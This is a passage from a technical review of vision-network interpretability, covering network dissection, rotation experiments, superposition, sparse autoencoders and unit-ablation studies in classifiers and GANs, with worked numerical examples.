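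The number of different concepts rose from under 100 in the early layers to about twice that in the late ones. Many units in early layers shared a label, such as the 19 labelled "green" in the first layer of one model. Dorszewski and colleagues analysed only the units that scored above their own layer's average. This kept the number of labelled units at about 310 to 330 per layer, which makes variety easier to compare across layers but hides any difference in how many units are interpretable. Fine-tuning these transformers on bird species or blood cells generally reduced the number of concepts in their late layers. AlexNet's detectors also changed during fine-tuning.

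The self-supervised networks tested in 2017 mostly detected textures, but not all newer ones do. In DINOv2, a transformer trained on 142 million images without labels, a large share of the units in late layers detected animals, plants and other natural things. Another self-supervised model, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images, was closer to the older pattern, with almost half of the labelled units in its middle layers detecting textures or materials.

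Training with human labels still seems to make single units more specific. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested how well individual units distinguish 12 broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as primates and furniture. A unit's score was the chance that it ranked a random picture from the group above one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. For primates, 107 units scored above 0.70 in a transformer trained with labels, compared with 30 in DINOv2, which was trained without class labels. The supervised model had more such units for 11 of the 12 groups, and neither model had any for food. But DINOv2 had at least one for nine of the groups.

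Training with captions again seems to increase the number of concepts a model encodes. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) counted the Broden concepts that directions in a model's last layer could distinguish. A direction, which is a weighted combination of units, counted as encoding a concept if it ranked images containing the concept above the rest with an average precision of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect ranking. CLIP models encoded more concepts than models trained on ImageNet labels, and the original CLIP models encoded between 77 and 105 concepts that neither their fine-tuned nor their supervised counterparts did.

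The kind of text also mattered. Models trained on ImageNet photographs with their original web titles encoded relatively many concepts, but a version whose text also included tags encoded barely more than a supervised ResNet-50. These counts are not comparable with those from 2017, because one direction could count for many concepts. In the CLIP models, the average ranged from three to 16 concepts per direction. Crabbé and colleagues took this as a sign that the directions mix many concepts, although some of those concepts may just occur together, as roads and cars do. A larger count can therefore come with directions that are harder to name.

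Human tests have not found clearer units in newer and larger networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which came fourth out of five in the 2017 ranking, and the latest models appeared less interpretable.

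Such tests avoid the problem of layer size by scoring a sample of units instead of counting concepts across the layer. The sample can be fairly small. In a pilot for *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people judged 80 DINOv2 units, whose interpretability scores averaged 0.556. Repeated random samples of 30 of those units averaged 0.554, with a standard deviation of 0.014. However, an average per unit does not measure the variety of concepts, so a large layer can match more concepts than GoogLeNet's even if its typical unit is no easier to interpret.

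## Are single units special, or would other directions do as well?

Network dissection labels each unit separately, which is only worth doing if single units match concepts better than other quantities computed from the same layer. The main alternative is a direction, a weighted combination of the layer's units. A single unit is the simplest direction, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the rest. A layer of 256 units has 256 such directions and infinitely many others.

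Bau and his co-authors set out two explanations for readable units. The first is that almost any direction in the layer is readable, so single units are not special. This was the default view at the time. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. The second is that readable directions are rare, and training lines them up with individual units. Random mixtures of units should be about as readable as single units under the first explanation, but less readable under the second.

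### The rotation experiment

Bau and his co-authors ran the test on the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene:

1. At each position in an image, take the layer's 256 values as one list of numbers.
2. Draw a random orthogonal matrix Q with 256 rows and 256 columns. To do this, fill a matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then adjust the columns until each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others.
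3. Multiply every list by Q. Each of the 256 new units is a weighted combination of all the old ones, with the same weights at every position in every image.
4. Dissect the new units and count the unique detectors.

The new units included 80% fewer unique detectors than the original ones. If concepts appeared in almost any direction, the mixing might have changed which concepts were detected, but the number of unique detectors should have stayed about the same.

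The mixing removes no information. The original network is g(f(x)), where f is everything up to this layer and g is everything after it. The transposed matrix Qᵀ reverses Q, so a network that mixes the layer's output into r = Qf(x) and then computes g(Qᵀr) gives the same output as the original for every image. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions while one has five times as many unique detectors as the other.

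The team also tried partial rotations Q^α, with α between 0 and 1. If Q turned a plane by 60 degrees, Q^0.5 would turn it by 30. The count fell as α rose, so the loss depends on how far the new directions are from the original units.

Algebraically, some later layers can undo the mixing, but training might not find them. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, froze it through the last convolutional layer and its pooling step, and retrained the layers above from random weights. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original units as input and to 51.7% with randomly rotated ones, so the later layers learned about as well from the rotated units.

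They also repeated the full rotation ten times on this network and ten times on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both networks, and it fell more in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

For five concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit with the best combination from a rotated layer. Single units usually did better on both IoU and the appearance of their top images. For heads, however, the images that most strongly activated the combination looked highly consistent, and only its IoU over the whole dataset revealed the worse match. Somebody who looked only at top images could easily have judged the two equally meaningful, which may help explain why the 2013 observation looked so different.

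### Why mixing keeps the information but blurs the labels

Suppose a layer has only two units, one for lamps and one for beds. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives a "sum" unit, 0.71 × (lamp + bed), and a "difference" unit, 0.71 × (bed − lamp). The table shows their values on four patches of an image.

| Patch | Lamp unit | Bed unit | Sum unit | Difference unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
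| Bed only | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Lamp beside bed | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Bare wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can recover the original values from the new ones. The lamp value is 0.71 × (sum − difference), and the bed value is 0.71 × (sum + difference). A later layer can do the same, because it computes weighted sums.

But network dissection tests each unit separately, and neither new unit picks out lamps or beds. A threshold of 7 on the sum unit marks all three patches with furniture, and a threshold of 8 marks only the patch with both objects. The difference unit has the same value for a bed beside a lamp as for a bare wall. If we count whole patches instead of pixels, each original unit can reach an IoU of 1, while no threshold on either new unit gives an IoU above 2/3 for lamps or beds.

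The blurring is much worse with 256 units. The squares of the weights in each new unit add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. A lamp activation of 10 then changes a typical new unit by only about 0.6, and the other 255 units contribute to it as well.

### What could tie concepts to units

The rotation experiment does not explain why training would favour the unit directions. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the cause is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero after each weighted sum.

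ReLU acts on each unit separately, so its effect depends on which directions the units represent. Suppose we rotated the lamp and bed values before applying ReLU. A very strong lamp response, 20 for lamp and 0 for bed, would give a sum of 14.1 and a difference of −14.1, which ReLU would change to 0. A lamp beside a bed also gives 14.1 and 0, so no later layer could distinguish the two patches. Bau and his co-authors avoided this problem by reversing their rotation before any further ReLU.

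Godfrey and colleagues asked which linear changes to a layer's values before ReLU can always be matched by a linear change afterwards. In symbols, they looked for invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies ReLU(Ax) = B·ReLU(x) for every x. The only such matrices reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number. They also proved that if all these changes map a finite set of directions onto itself, every direction in the set must be that of a single unit or its negative. ReLU therefore singles out the unit directions mathematically, but the proof does not show that training aligns concepts with them.

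They then used network dissection to test the idea on three networks trained on ImageNet:

- **A standard ResNet-50:** The share of units that matched a concept fell as the rotation grew, as it had in AlexNet.
- **A ResNet-50 without ReLU at the output of each block:** The share stayed about level.
- **ConvNeXt, which also has no such function at that point:** The share rose.

This supports the explanation that ReLU ties concepts to units. However, the two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer matching units in every rotation, so rotation could remove fewer matches. Godfrey and colleagues also trained the modified ResNet-50 themselves but downloaded the standard one, so differences in training could have contributed. Their theory leaves out standard training techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

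A separate experiment suggests that units partly carry over from one training run to another. Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small networks from different starting weights, then connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. When the connection could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell from about 91% by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. When it could mix units freely, the combined network nearly matched the originals. If the unit directions were arbitrary, reordering and rescaling should have worked badly. But the remaining gap means that one network's units are not just reordered and rescaled copies of the other's.

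### The batch normalisation result

Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet sharply reduced the number of detectors, even though accuracy rose slightly. Bau and his co-authors suggest that the technique evens out differences in scale, which makes it easier for the network to rotate its internal directions as it trains. This would affect the units much as a random rotation does.

They present this as an intuition and did not test it. The work on symmetries gives it only limited support. Godfrey and colleagues show that, with batch normalisation, changing the scale of a unit does not affect the network's output. Mixing units can still affect it. Any drift away from the unit directions would have to come from how training proceeds.

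The result may also be specific to AlexNet. ResNet and DenseNet normally include batch normalisation, yet they had the highest numbers of unique detectors among the five architectures that the MIT group compared. This does not contradict the AlexNet comparison, because the two networks differ from AlexNet in many other ways, but it shows that a network can have both batch normalisation and many detectors.

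### Beating random directions is not the same as being best

The rotation experiment compares units only with random directions, which are a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction typically makes an angle of about 86 degrees with any direction chosen in advance. If some direction other than a unit matched lamps very well, a random rotation would almost certainly miss it. The partial rotations have the same limitation, because they move away from the units along random paths. So the experiment shows that units are closer to readable directions than random directions are, but other directions could still match concepts better.

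In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec used labels to search for other directions. For each concept, it learned the weighted combination of units that best fit the labels. A single unit is one such combination, so the best combination must fit the training labels at least as well as the best unit. The important comparison is therefore how much better the combination does than the unit on new images.

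Results from interpretable basis decomposition, a similar supervised method from 2018, give some idea of the size of the gain. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, tested it on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes. Its directions had an average IoU of 0.20 with their concepts, compared with 0.07 for single units in the same layer. Precision, the share of the active area that lay on the concept, averaged 0.84 compared with 0.69 for single units. Recall, the share of the concept that the active area covered, was 0.60 compared with 0.20.

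Better directions explain only part of that gain. The concepts differed between the two sets, and the supervised method also learns the threshold above which a direction counts as active. When Doumanoglou and colleagues kept directions they had learned without labels and used labels only to choose better thresholds, average recall rose from 0.20 to 0.43, while precision fell from 0.81 to 0.60. Low recall can therefore result from a strict threshold as well as from a poor direction.

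### Polysemantic units and superposition

Some units, called polysemantic units, respond to several unrelated concepts. A possible example from the MIT group's results is unit 759 in one layer of GoogLeNet, which is active on white ellipsoids and on jets. The group describes this as a generalisation, since both are pale and rounded, but the unit would be polysemantic if the rest of the network treated the two as separate. Network dissection keeps only the best label for each unit, so its counts do not show how common polysemantic units are.

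A leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as the idea that a network may represent more features than it has units, by giving each feature a direction instead of a unit. (A feature here is any property that the network keeps track of, whether or not people have a name for it.)

Suppose the network with the two-unit layer must also represent dogs but has no third unit. It could represent a dog by making both existing units moderately active, with a value of 7 each. Both units would then be polysemantic. The sum unit, which was a poor detector for lamps and beds, would be a good one for dogs because its value is 9.9 for a dog and 7.1 for a lamp or a bed, so a threshold of 8 separates them.

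The arrangement fails when a lamp stands beside a bed, because the sum is then 14.1 and the network would wrongly detect a dog. It works as long as lamps and beds rarely appear in the same patch. Superposition is therefore most useful for features that rarely occur together.

Network dissection could miss the lamp unit's response to dogs. With a threshold of 8, the unit counts as active on lamps and inactive on dogs, so it would be labelled only "lamp" even though its value for dogs is 7.

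Superposition also means that a better rotation would not solve the problem. A rotation of 256 units gives only 256 perpendicular directions, so if the layer represents 1,000 features, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. A similar point comes up in the debate over "grandmother neurons". *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that spreading information across many neurons would explain how a limited number of them can represent an almost unlimited range of stimuli.

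### Learned directions scored by network dissection

Doumanoglou and colleagues look for two directions for each concept. The layer's values change along the encoding direction when the concept is present. The decoding direction gives the weights that recover how strongly the concept is present. The two directions can differ when something else affects the same units.

For example, suppose a lamp of strength a adds a × (1, 0) to the values of two units, and brightness of strength b adds b × (0.6, 0.8). A patch with a = 5 and b = 10 has the values (11, 8). The first unit's value, 11, mixes lamp with brightness. Applying the weights (1, −0.75) to both values gives 11 − 6 = 5, which is the lamp strength alone, because brightness contributes b × (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 0. The lamp's encoding direction is (1, 0), and its decoding direction is (1, −0.75).

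Their method learns the pairs without concept labels. It groups the values from many image patches so that each patch belongs to only a few groups. It also uses the later layers as a guide. If we change a patch's values until every concept detector is uncertain, the network's prediction should become uncertain too. They use network dissection with Broden only afterwards, to name the decoding directions.

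One comparison used three sets of 512 directions in the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, which has 512 units. The directions in one set came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the units' values vary most.

| Set of directions | Detectors | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 414 | 204 |
| Learned pairs | 407 | 269 |
| PCA | 180 | 63 |

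The learned directions matched 269 concepts and the units matched 204, a gain of 32%, although slightly fewer directions than units counted as detectors. The gain therefore comes from having fewer detectors that match the same concept. Scenes, whose labels cover whole images, account for 165 of the 269 concepts and 135 of the 204. Without scenes, the directions matched 104 concepts and the units 69, a gain of 51%.

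All three sets have the same number of directions, so the learned units did not have more chances to match concepts. The PCA result also shows that choosing directions systematically is not enough to match as many concepts as the units do. PCA picks the directions along which the values vary most, but these matched 69% fewer concepts.

The authors also scored five networks across all IoU cut-offs between 0 and 1, rather than only at 0.04. They counted the different concepts matched above each cut-off, then averaged the counts. The scores are low because few matches exceed the higher cut-offs.

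| Network | Single units | Learned pairs | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 18.7 | 37.0 | 5.6 |
| EfficientNet | 7.1 | 19.0 | 3.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 14.3 | 31.2 | 4.2 |
| VGG16 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 3.5 |
| ResNet50 | 16.6 | 36.0 | 3.6 |

In four of the networks, the learned directions scored at least about twice as high as single units. In VGG16 they scored only slightly higher, so single units are not always a poor choice. The largest relative gain was in EfficientNet, whose activation function is smoother than ReLU and lets some negative values through. That fits the idea that ReLU makes concepts line up with single units, but the networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

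Another approach chooses directions by their effect on a prediction. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) insert an orthogonal matrix and its inverse into a network, which leaves its output unchanged, as in the rotation experiment. They search for groups of directions that contribute strongly to a chosen output, rather than drawing the matrix at random. For VGG16's "basketball" score, they found four groups, corresponding to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. In this method, a concept can take up several directions, so no single unit or combination of units would fully describe it.

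### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that turns a layer's values into a list of numbers, usually longer than the original, and then rebuilds the values from that list. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt values and active entries, so only a few entries are active for any input. Each entry has its own direction, which researchers hope will stand for one feature.

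A sparse autoencoder can learn more directions than the layer has units, so it can in principle separate features in superposition, which a rotation cannot do. Researchers first used the approach widely on language models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended it to vision transformers, training autoencoders on the values the network computes for randomly sampled image patches. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) cites studies that used sparse autoencoders to recover interpretable directions from CLIP's image network.

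Network dissection can name these entries too, but counts of unique detectors again favour the larger set, because an autoencoder with 5,000 entries has about ten times as many chances to match a concept as a layer with 512 units. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* notes that the names can be no more detailed than the fixed list of labels.

Clear-looking examples do not settle the question either. The 2025 work on vision transformers requires explanations to be testable in controlled experiments, and according to the aircraft study, a feature's top images can look coherent even if the feature has no influence on the network's output.

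### What remains of the case for single units

These results undermine the idea that concepts naturally correspond to single units, but there are still good reasons to study units. In networks with ReLU, units match far more concepts than random or PCA directions do. Units are also fixed by the network, so two researchers who dissect the same layer start from the same directions, whereas learned directions depend on the choices made in finding them. When Doumanoglou and colleagues learned 384 directions in ResNet18 instead of 512, the number of unique detectors fell from 269 to 194, slightly below the 204 for single units.

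Directions that are easier to name do not always affect the output more. Doumanoglou and colleagues changed a layer's values along each direction and measured how consistently this raised or lowered the probability of each class, on a scale from 0 to 1. In ResNet18, the average was 0.74 for PCA directions, 0.69 for single units and 0.63 for the learned pairs, the reverse of their order by number of concepts. The researchers suggest that a direction with a clear meaning may affect only a few classes, while a mixed one affects many. In VGG16, however, the learned pairs had the most influence, at 0.90 against 0.87 for single units.

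## Does the network use the units that match concepts?

Researchers test whether later layers use a unit that matches a concept by ablating it, which means setting its output to zero at every position and leaving the other units as they are. They then measure which predictions get worse.

The first ablation studies seemed to disagree about whether units with a clear role matter more than others, mostly because the researchers measured different things.

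### Class selectivity and overall performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated units in three image classifiers. One was a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). The second was an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the third was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one output class matter more than the rest. They scored each unit's class selectivity with this formula:

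selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_−max is its mean activation on all the other classes. For a convolutional unit, the activation on each image is the average of its activation map. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. A unit that averages 6 on trucks and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

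They then compared each unit's selectivity with the damage from removing it, using rank correlation. This measure is 1 if two orderings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.095 for the digit network, where many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. For the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for nearly all of this correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network too, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

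Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images were less affected by the loss of units than the five that did worst. They concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them might give a misleading picture of how it works.

One proposed explanation for the earlier finding that networks with more concept detectors do better on new tasks is that the networks compared differed in size and depth. If a fixed share of units match concepts, a larger network will have more detectors even if they contribute nothing to its accuracy.

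However, class selectivity is not the same as a match with a concept. The authors state that they did not examine selectivity for features, and that it is unclear whether their results apply to it. A unit can detect a concept perfectly and still be only moderately class-selective. For example, four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (cats, deer, dogs and horses) are furry animals. Suppose a unit detects fur perfectly, with a mean activation of 10 on each of those classes and 0 on the other six. Its mean activation over the nine classes other than its highest, μ_−max, is 30/9, or about 3.3, so its selectivity is only 0.5. A unit that responded only to cats would score 1.

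### Losses concentrated in a few classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Three of them had co-written the original network dissection paper. They agreed that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but they also measured the accuracy for each class separately.

For example, unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom".

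Both results can be true. The test set has 200 images of every class, so the overall loss is the average of the 365 class losses. A loss of 23 points in one class adds only 0.06 points to the overall loss. The two bedroom-like classes account for about 0.1 points, roughly half of the total.

Removing other units had effects similar to removing the bed unit. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. More than half of the units in that layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed, but removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

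Picking out the worst of 365 classes will always turn up some large losses by chance, so the researchers ran a control. They rotated the layer's values at random, as in the earlier rotation experiment, removed one of the new directions, and reversed the rotation. They again recorded the worst-hit class. Removing a single unit generally damaged the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, so chance does not explain the result.

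Removing more units lowered accuracy further. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever remaining unit lowered that class's accuracy most. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units had a negligible effect. The 28% and 40% figures may be somewhat too high if the researchers chose the units and measured the losses on the same images.

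They then asked which properties of a unit predict the damage:

- **Class selectivity:** More selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-hit class.
- **Best IoU with a concept:** This showed the same pattern, but its link with damage to the worst-hit class was weaker. The authors suggest that units matching a concept contribute to many classes, which makes sense for a bed unit.
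- **Size of the weights:** The sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted both kinds of damage, although it has nothing to do with what the unit responds to.

In a second test, the researchers tried to predict which class would lose most when a unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the network and tested it on the 512 units of two other copies. The classifier predicted the right class for 38.67% of units when it used each unit's IoU scores with all the concepts, and for 38.08% when it used class selectivity scores. The difference is three units out of 512, so neither measure was clearly better. Both did far better than guessing among 365 classes, which means that a unit's concepts carry information about what the network uses it for.

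Training can also change how much a network depends on single units. When Zhou and colleagues added 50% dropout to the last convolutional layer, as well as the fully connected layers above it, the network was about 2% less accurate. Removing any one unit then did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer units in the layer matched concepts. Units in the layer below became more important to single classes, perhaps compensating for the change.

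### Training networks with more or less selectivity

Ablation shows whether a trained network depends on a unit. It cannot show whether the network had to learn such a unit in the first place, because the later layers learned their weights with the unit present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

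loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

The mean averages over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. If α is negative, selective units raise the loss, so training discourages them. A positive α encourages them, and at zero the network trains as usual. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

| Network and dataset | Change in mean class selectivity | Test accuracy |
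|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | Fell by about 1% |

Encouraging selectivity had the opposite effect. ResNet18's accuracy fell even at the weakest setting tested and dropped to about 25% at α = 5.

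These networks do not need highly class-selective units, but a network that could have learned to do without such units may still use the ones it has. The bed unit contributes to "bedroom" in one trained AlexNet, and that would still be true if another network recognised bedrooms without a bed unit.

A network could also satisfy the new term by moving its selectivity into combinations of units, as a rotation would. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the linear combinations with the highest class selectivity. Even these became less selective as training discouraged selectivity more strongly, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the highest selectivity they could find hardly changed. Object detectors are most common in the last layers, so the result is weakest in the layers that matter most for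 network dissection.

Like the 2018 study, the experiment concerns output classes. Results can differ for simpler features. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing units strongly selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

The position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) proposes a more direct test, which is to remove units selective for a particular feature, such as curves. If the network needs those units, accuracy should fall on images containing the feature, and removing more selective units should cause a larger fall. The paper then suggests removing the best combination of units for curves. If this lowers accuracy more than removing the single units does, the network relies more on the combination.

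The random rotations in the ablation study by Zhou and colleagues do not provide this comparison, because they are as weak a baseline here as for detector counts.

### The ski resort units

In 2020, Bau and colleagues looked at how many units a class depends on. For each of the 365 classes, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene network by how much removing each one lowered accuracy for that class. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects of removal on other images to avoid overstating the loss of accuracy.

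The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the balanced accuracy for telling ski resorts from other scenes (guessing gives 50%) and the overall accuracy across all 365 classes.

| Units removed | "Ski resort" | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
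| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy can make the losses look smaller than they are. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. With four units removed, it would recognise about 28%, and with 20 removed, about 7%.

The pattern holds for other classes. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. The network therefore relies on a small part of the layer for each class, and that part differs between classes.

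However, the researchers chose these units for their importance, not for how well they matched a concept, so the experiment would have worked the same way if none of the 20 had a recognisable role. Two other findings do connect importance with concepts. The labels of the top four units make sense for ski resorts. Bau and colleagues also took the four most important units for each class and counted how many classes each unit was important to. Units important to many classes tended to have a higher IoU with their best concept, while those important to one class or none were harder to interpret.

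This second result helps explain why class selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's overall importance. A snow unit can help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and mountain paths, so it may match its concept well without being selective for one class. But the result is still a correlation, and some important units may match no concept on the list.

Images designed to fool the network provide some further evidence. An attacker can change a photograph's pixels so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network gives it the wrong label. In one case, the network labelled a ski resort as a bedroom. Activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, although the picture contained no beds, heads or sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activation changed most were those that ablation had identified as important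 to the original or false class.

The attack had changed the output without switching off any units by hand, so this result supports the importance rankings. It does not test whether the concept labels are right. To test the labels, it would help to choose units by their IoU with a concept, remove them, and see what happens to the concept itself. The same group did this with image generators.

### Switching objects on and off in an image generator

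*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied image generators (GANs) trained to produce pictures of churches, kitchens, conference rooms and other scenes. Unlike a classifier, a generator produces a picture instead of taking one as input, so its units are active before the picture exists and are not detecting objects in it. A unit that overlaps with trees may help to draw them, or it may only tend to be active where other units draw them.

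To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers forced sets of units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to a high value typical of the object. A segmentation network then measured how much of the object appeared in the new pictures. The average causal effect of a set of units on an object c is:

effect = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here x_i is the picture with the units forced on, x_a is the picture with them forced off, and s_c is 1 wherever the segmentation network finds the object and 0 elsewhere. E is the average over pictures and positions. The researchers divided the result by how common the object normally is, to compare rare objects with common ones. For example, if trees cover 30% of the pixels with the units on, 5% with them off and 10% normally, the effect is (30 − 5)/10 = 2.5.

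In the 2020 version of the experiment, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees in one layer of the church generator. Switching them off removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is direct evidence that units chosen for their match with a concept help the generator produce that concept.

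In 2018, Bau and colleagues also searched for the set of units with the largest causal effect, starting from the IoU scores and adjusting how strongly each unit took part. Turning off the sets found this way removed more trees than turning off sets of the same size chosen by IoU alone, so some units that match trees well must do less to draw them than others that match less well.

**Removing other objects.** In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The authors suggest that a generator finds it hard to leave out objects that define a scene, such as the chairs in a conference room. Alternatively, more units may draw those objects, so enough remain after 20 are switched off. One dining room generator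 had 31 units matching tables or their parts, and a living room generator had 65 matching sofas.

When the researchers forced door units on at one position, a door often appeared if that position was on a building, especially where there was already a window. The door's size, style and angle suited the building. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door. In the later layers, the change also had a weaker effect near trees and sky than near buildings. A door unit's effect therefore depends on the other units, so "door unit" only partly describes its role.

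**Removing faults.** People looked through pictures for units that were active on visible faults, such as distorted patches, and found 20 among the 512 units of one layer in about ten minutes. Switching these units off improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired pictures 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the pictures with random units switched off, about what we would expect if those changes made no difference.

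We can learn more from interventions on a generator than on a classifier because the concept itself appears in the generator's output. When we remove a bed unit from a scene classifier, we can see that the classifier gets worse at recognising bedrooms, but it has no output for beds. The unit might have contributed something else common in bedrooms, such as pillows or a low ceiling. When we switch off tree units in a generator, we can see whether the trees disappear and whether anything else changes. We can also force the units on and see whether a tree appears in the right place.

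One weakness is that the same segmentation network helped choose the units and measured the results. If it often labelled bushes as trees, the experiment would count a loss of bushes as a loss of trees. Anyone can check for this by looking at the pictures to see whether the trees have gone.

### Is the effect large enough to count as representation?

Freiesleben's definition of representation requires evidence that the network uses a unit, as well as evidence that the unit responds to the concept, and he does not think the ablation results for classifiers provide evidence of use. By his reading, removing a unit lowers performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He notes that up to 37 units in ResNet match aeroplanes, and expects that removing all of them would only slightly reduce the network's ability to recognise aeroplanes.

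The usual answer is redundancy. Suppose ten units each add 1 to the score for "airfield" when they detect an aeroplane, and the network chooses that label whenever the score is above 6.5. Removing any one unit leaves a score of 9, so the prediction stays the same, but removing four lowers the score to 6 and the network no longer chooses "airfield". Someone who removed only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

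The experiments with several units suggest that something like this happens in real networks. Removing ten well-chosen units reduced a class's accuracy by over 40%, and removing 20 brought its balanced accuracy close to chance. These results make Freiesleben's guess about the 37 aeroplane units less plausible but don't refute it, because the researchers chose the units for how much their removal lowered accuracy, and nobody seems to have removed from ResNet all the units that match one concept.

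Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, tried to measure redundancy without removing units. For each unit, they generated an image that activated it strongly while keeping the rest of the layer as inactive as possible. They calculated the share of units in the layer that were more active on that image than the unit it was made for. A high share suggests that other units could replace that unit.

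In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, units with high class selectivity also had high shares, which would explain why removing these units does little damage. But the link weakened in deeper layers and did not appear in VGG16 trained on ImageNet. The measure also compares raw activations, so one unit may exceed another on every image just because its values are generally larger.

If every small effect is taken as a sign that the network has other copies of the unit, no ablation result could show that a unit is unimportant. Redundancy is a credible explanation only if removing the supposed copies together does much more damage than removing them separately.

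Even when redundancy holds, it supports a claim about groups of units more than one about single units. Twenty units may together be necessary for recognising ski resorts although none of them is necessary alone. Freiesleben's definition is compatible with this because it allows a combination of parts to represent a concept. He doubts that each unit does so by itself. He also regards generators as more promising than classifiers, and calls the GAN experiments "a strong step in the right direction" because they test what units do.

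### Ablation results from 2026

Several recent studies select units by what they respond to and then test whether the network uses them. They cover different kinds of network, and most do not use network dissection to choose the units.

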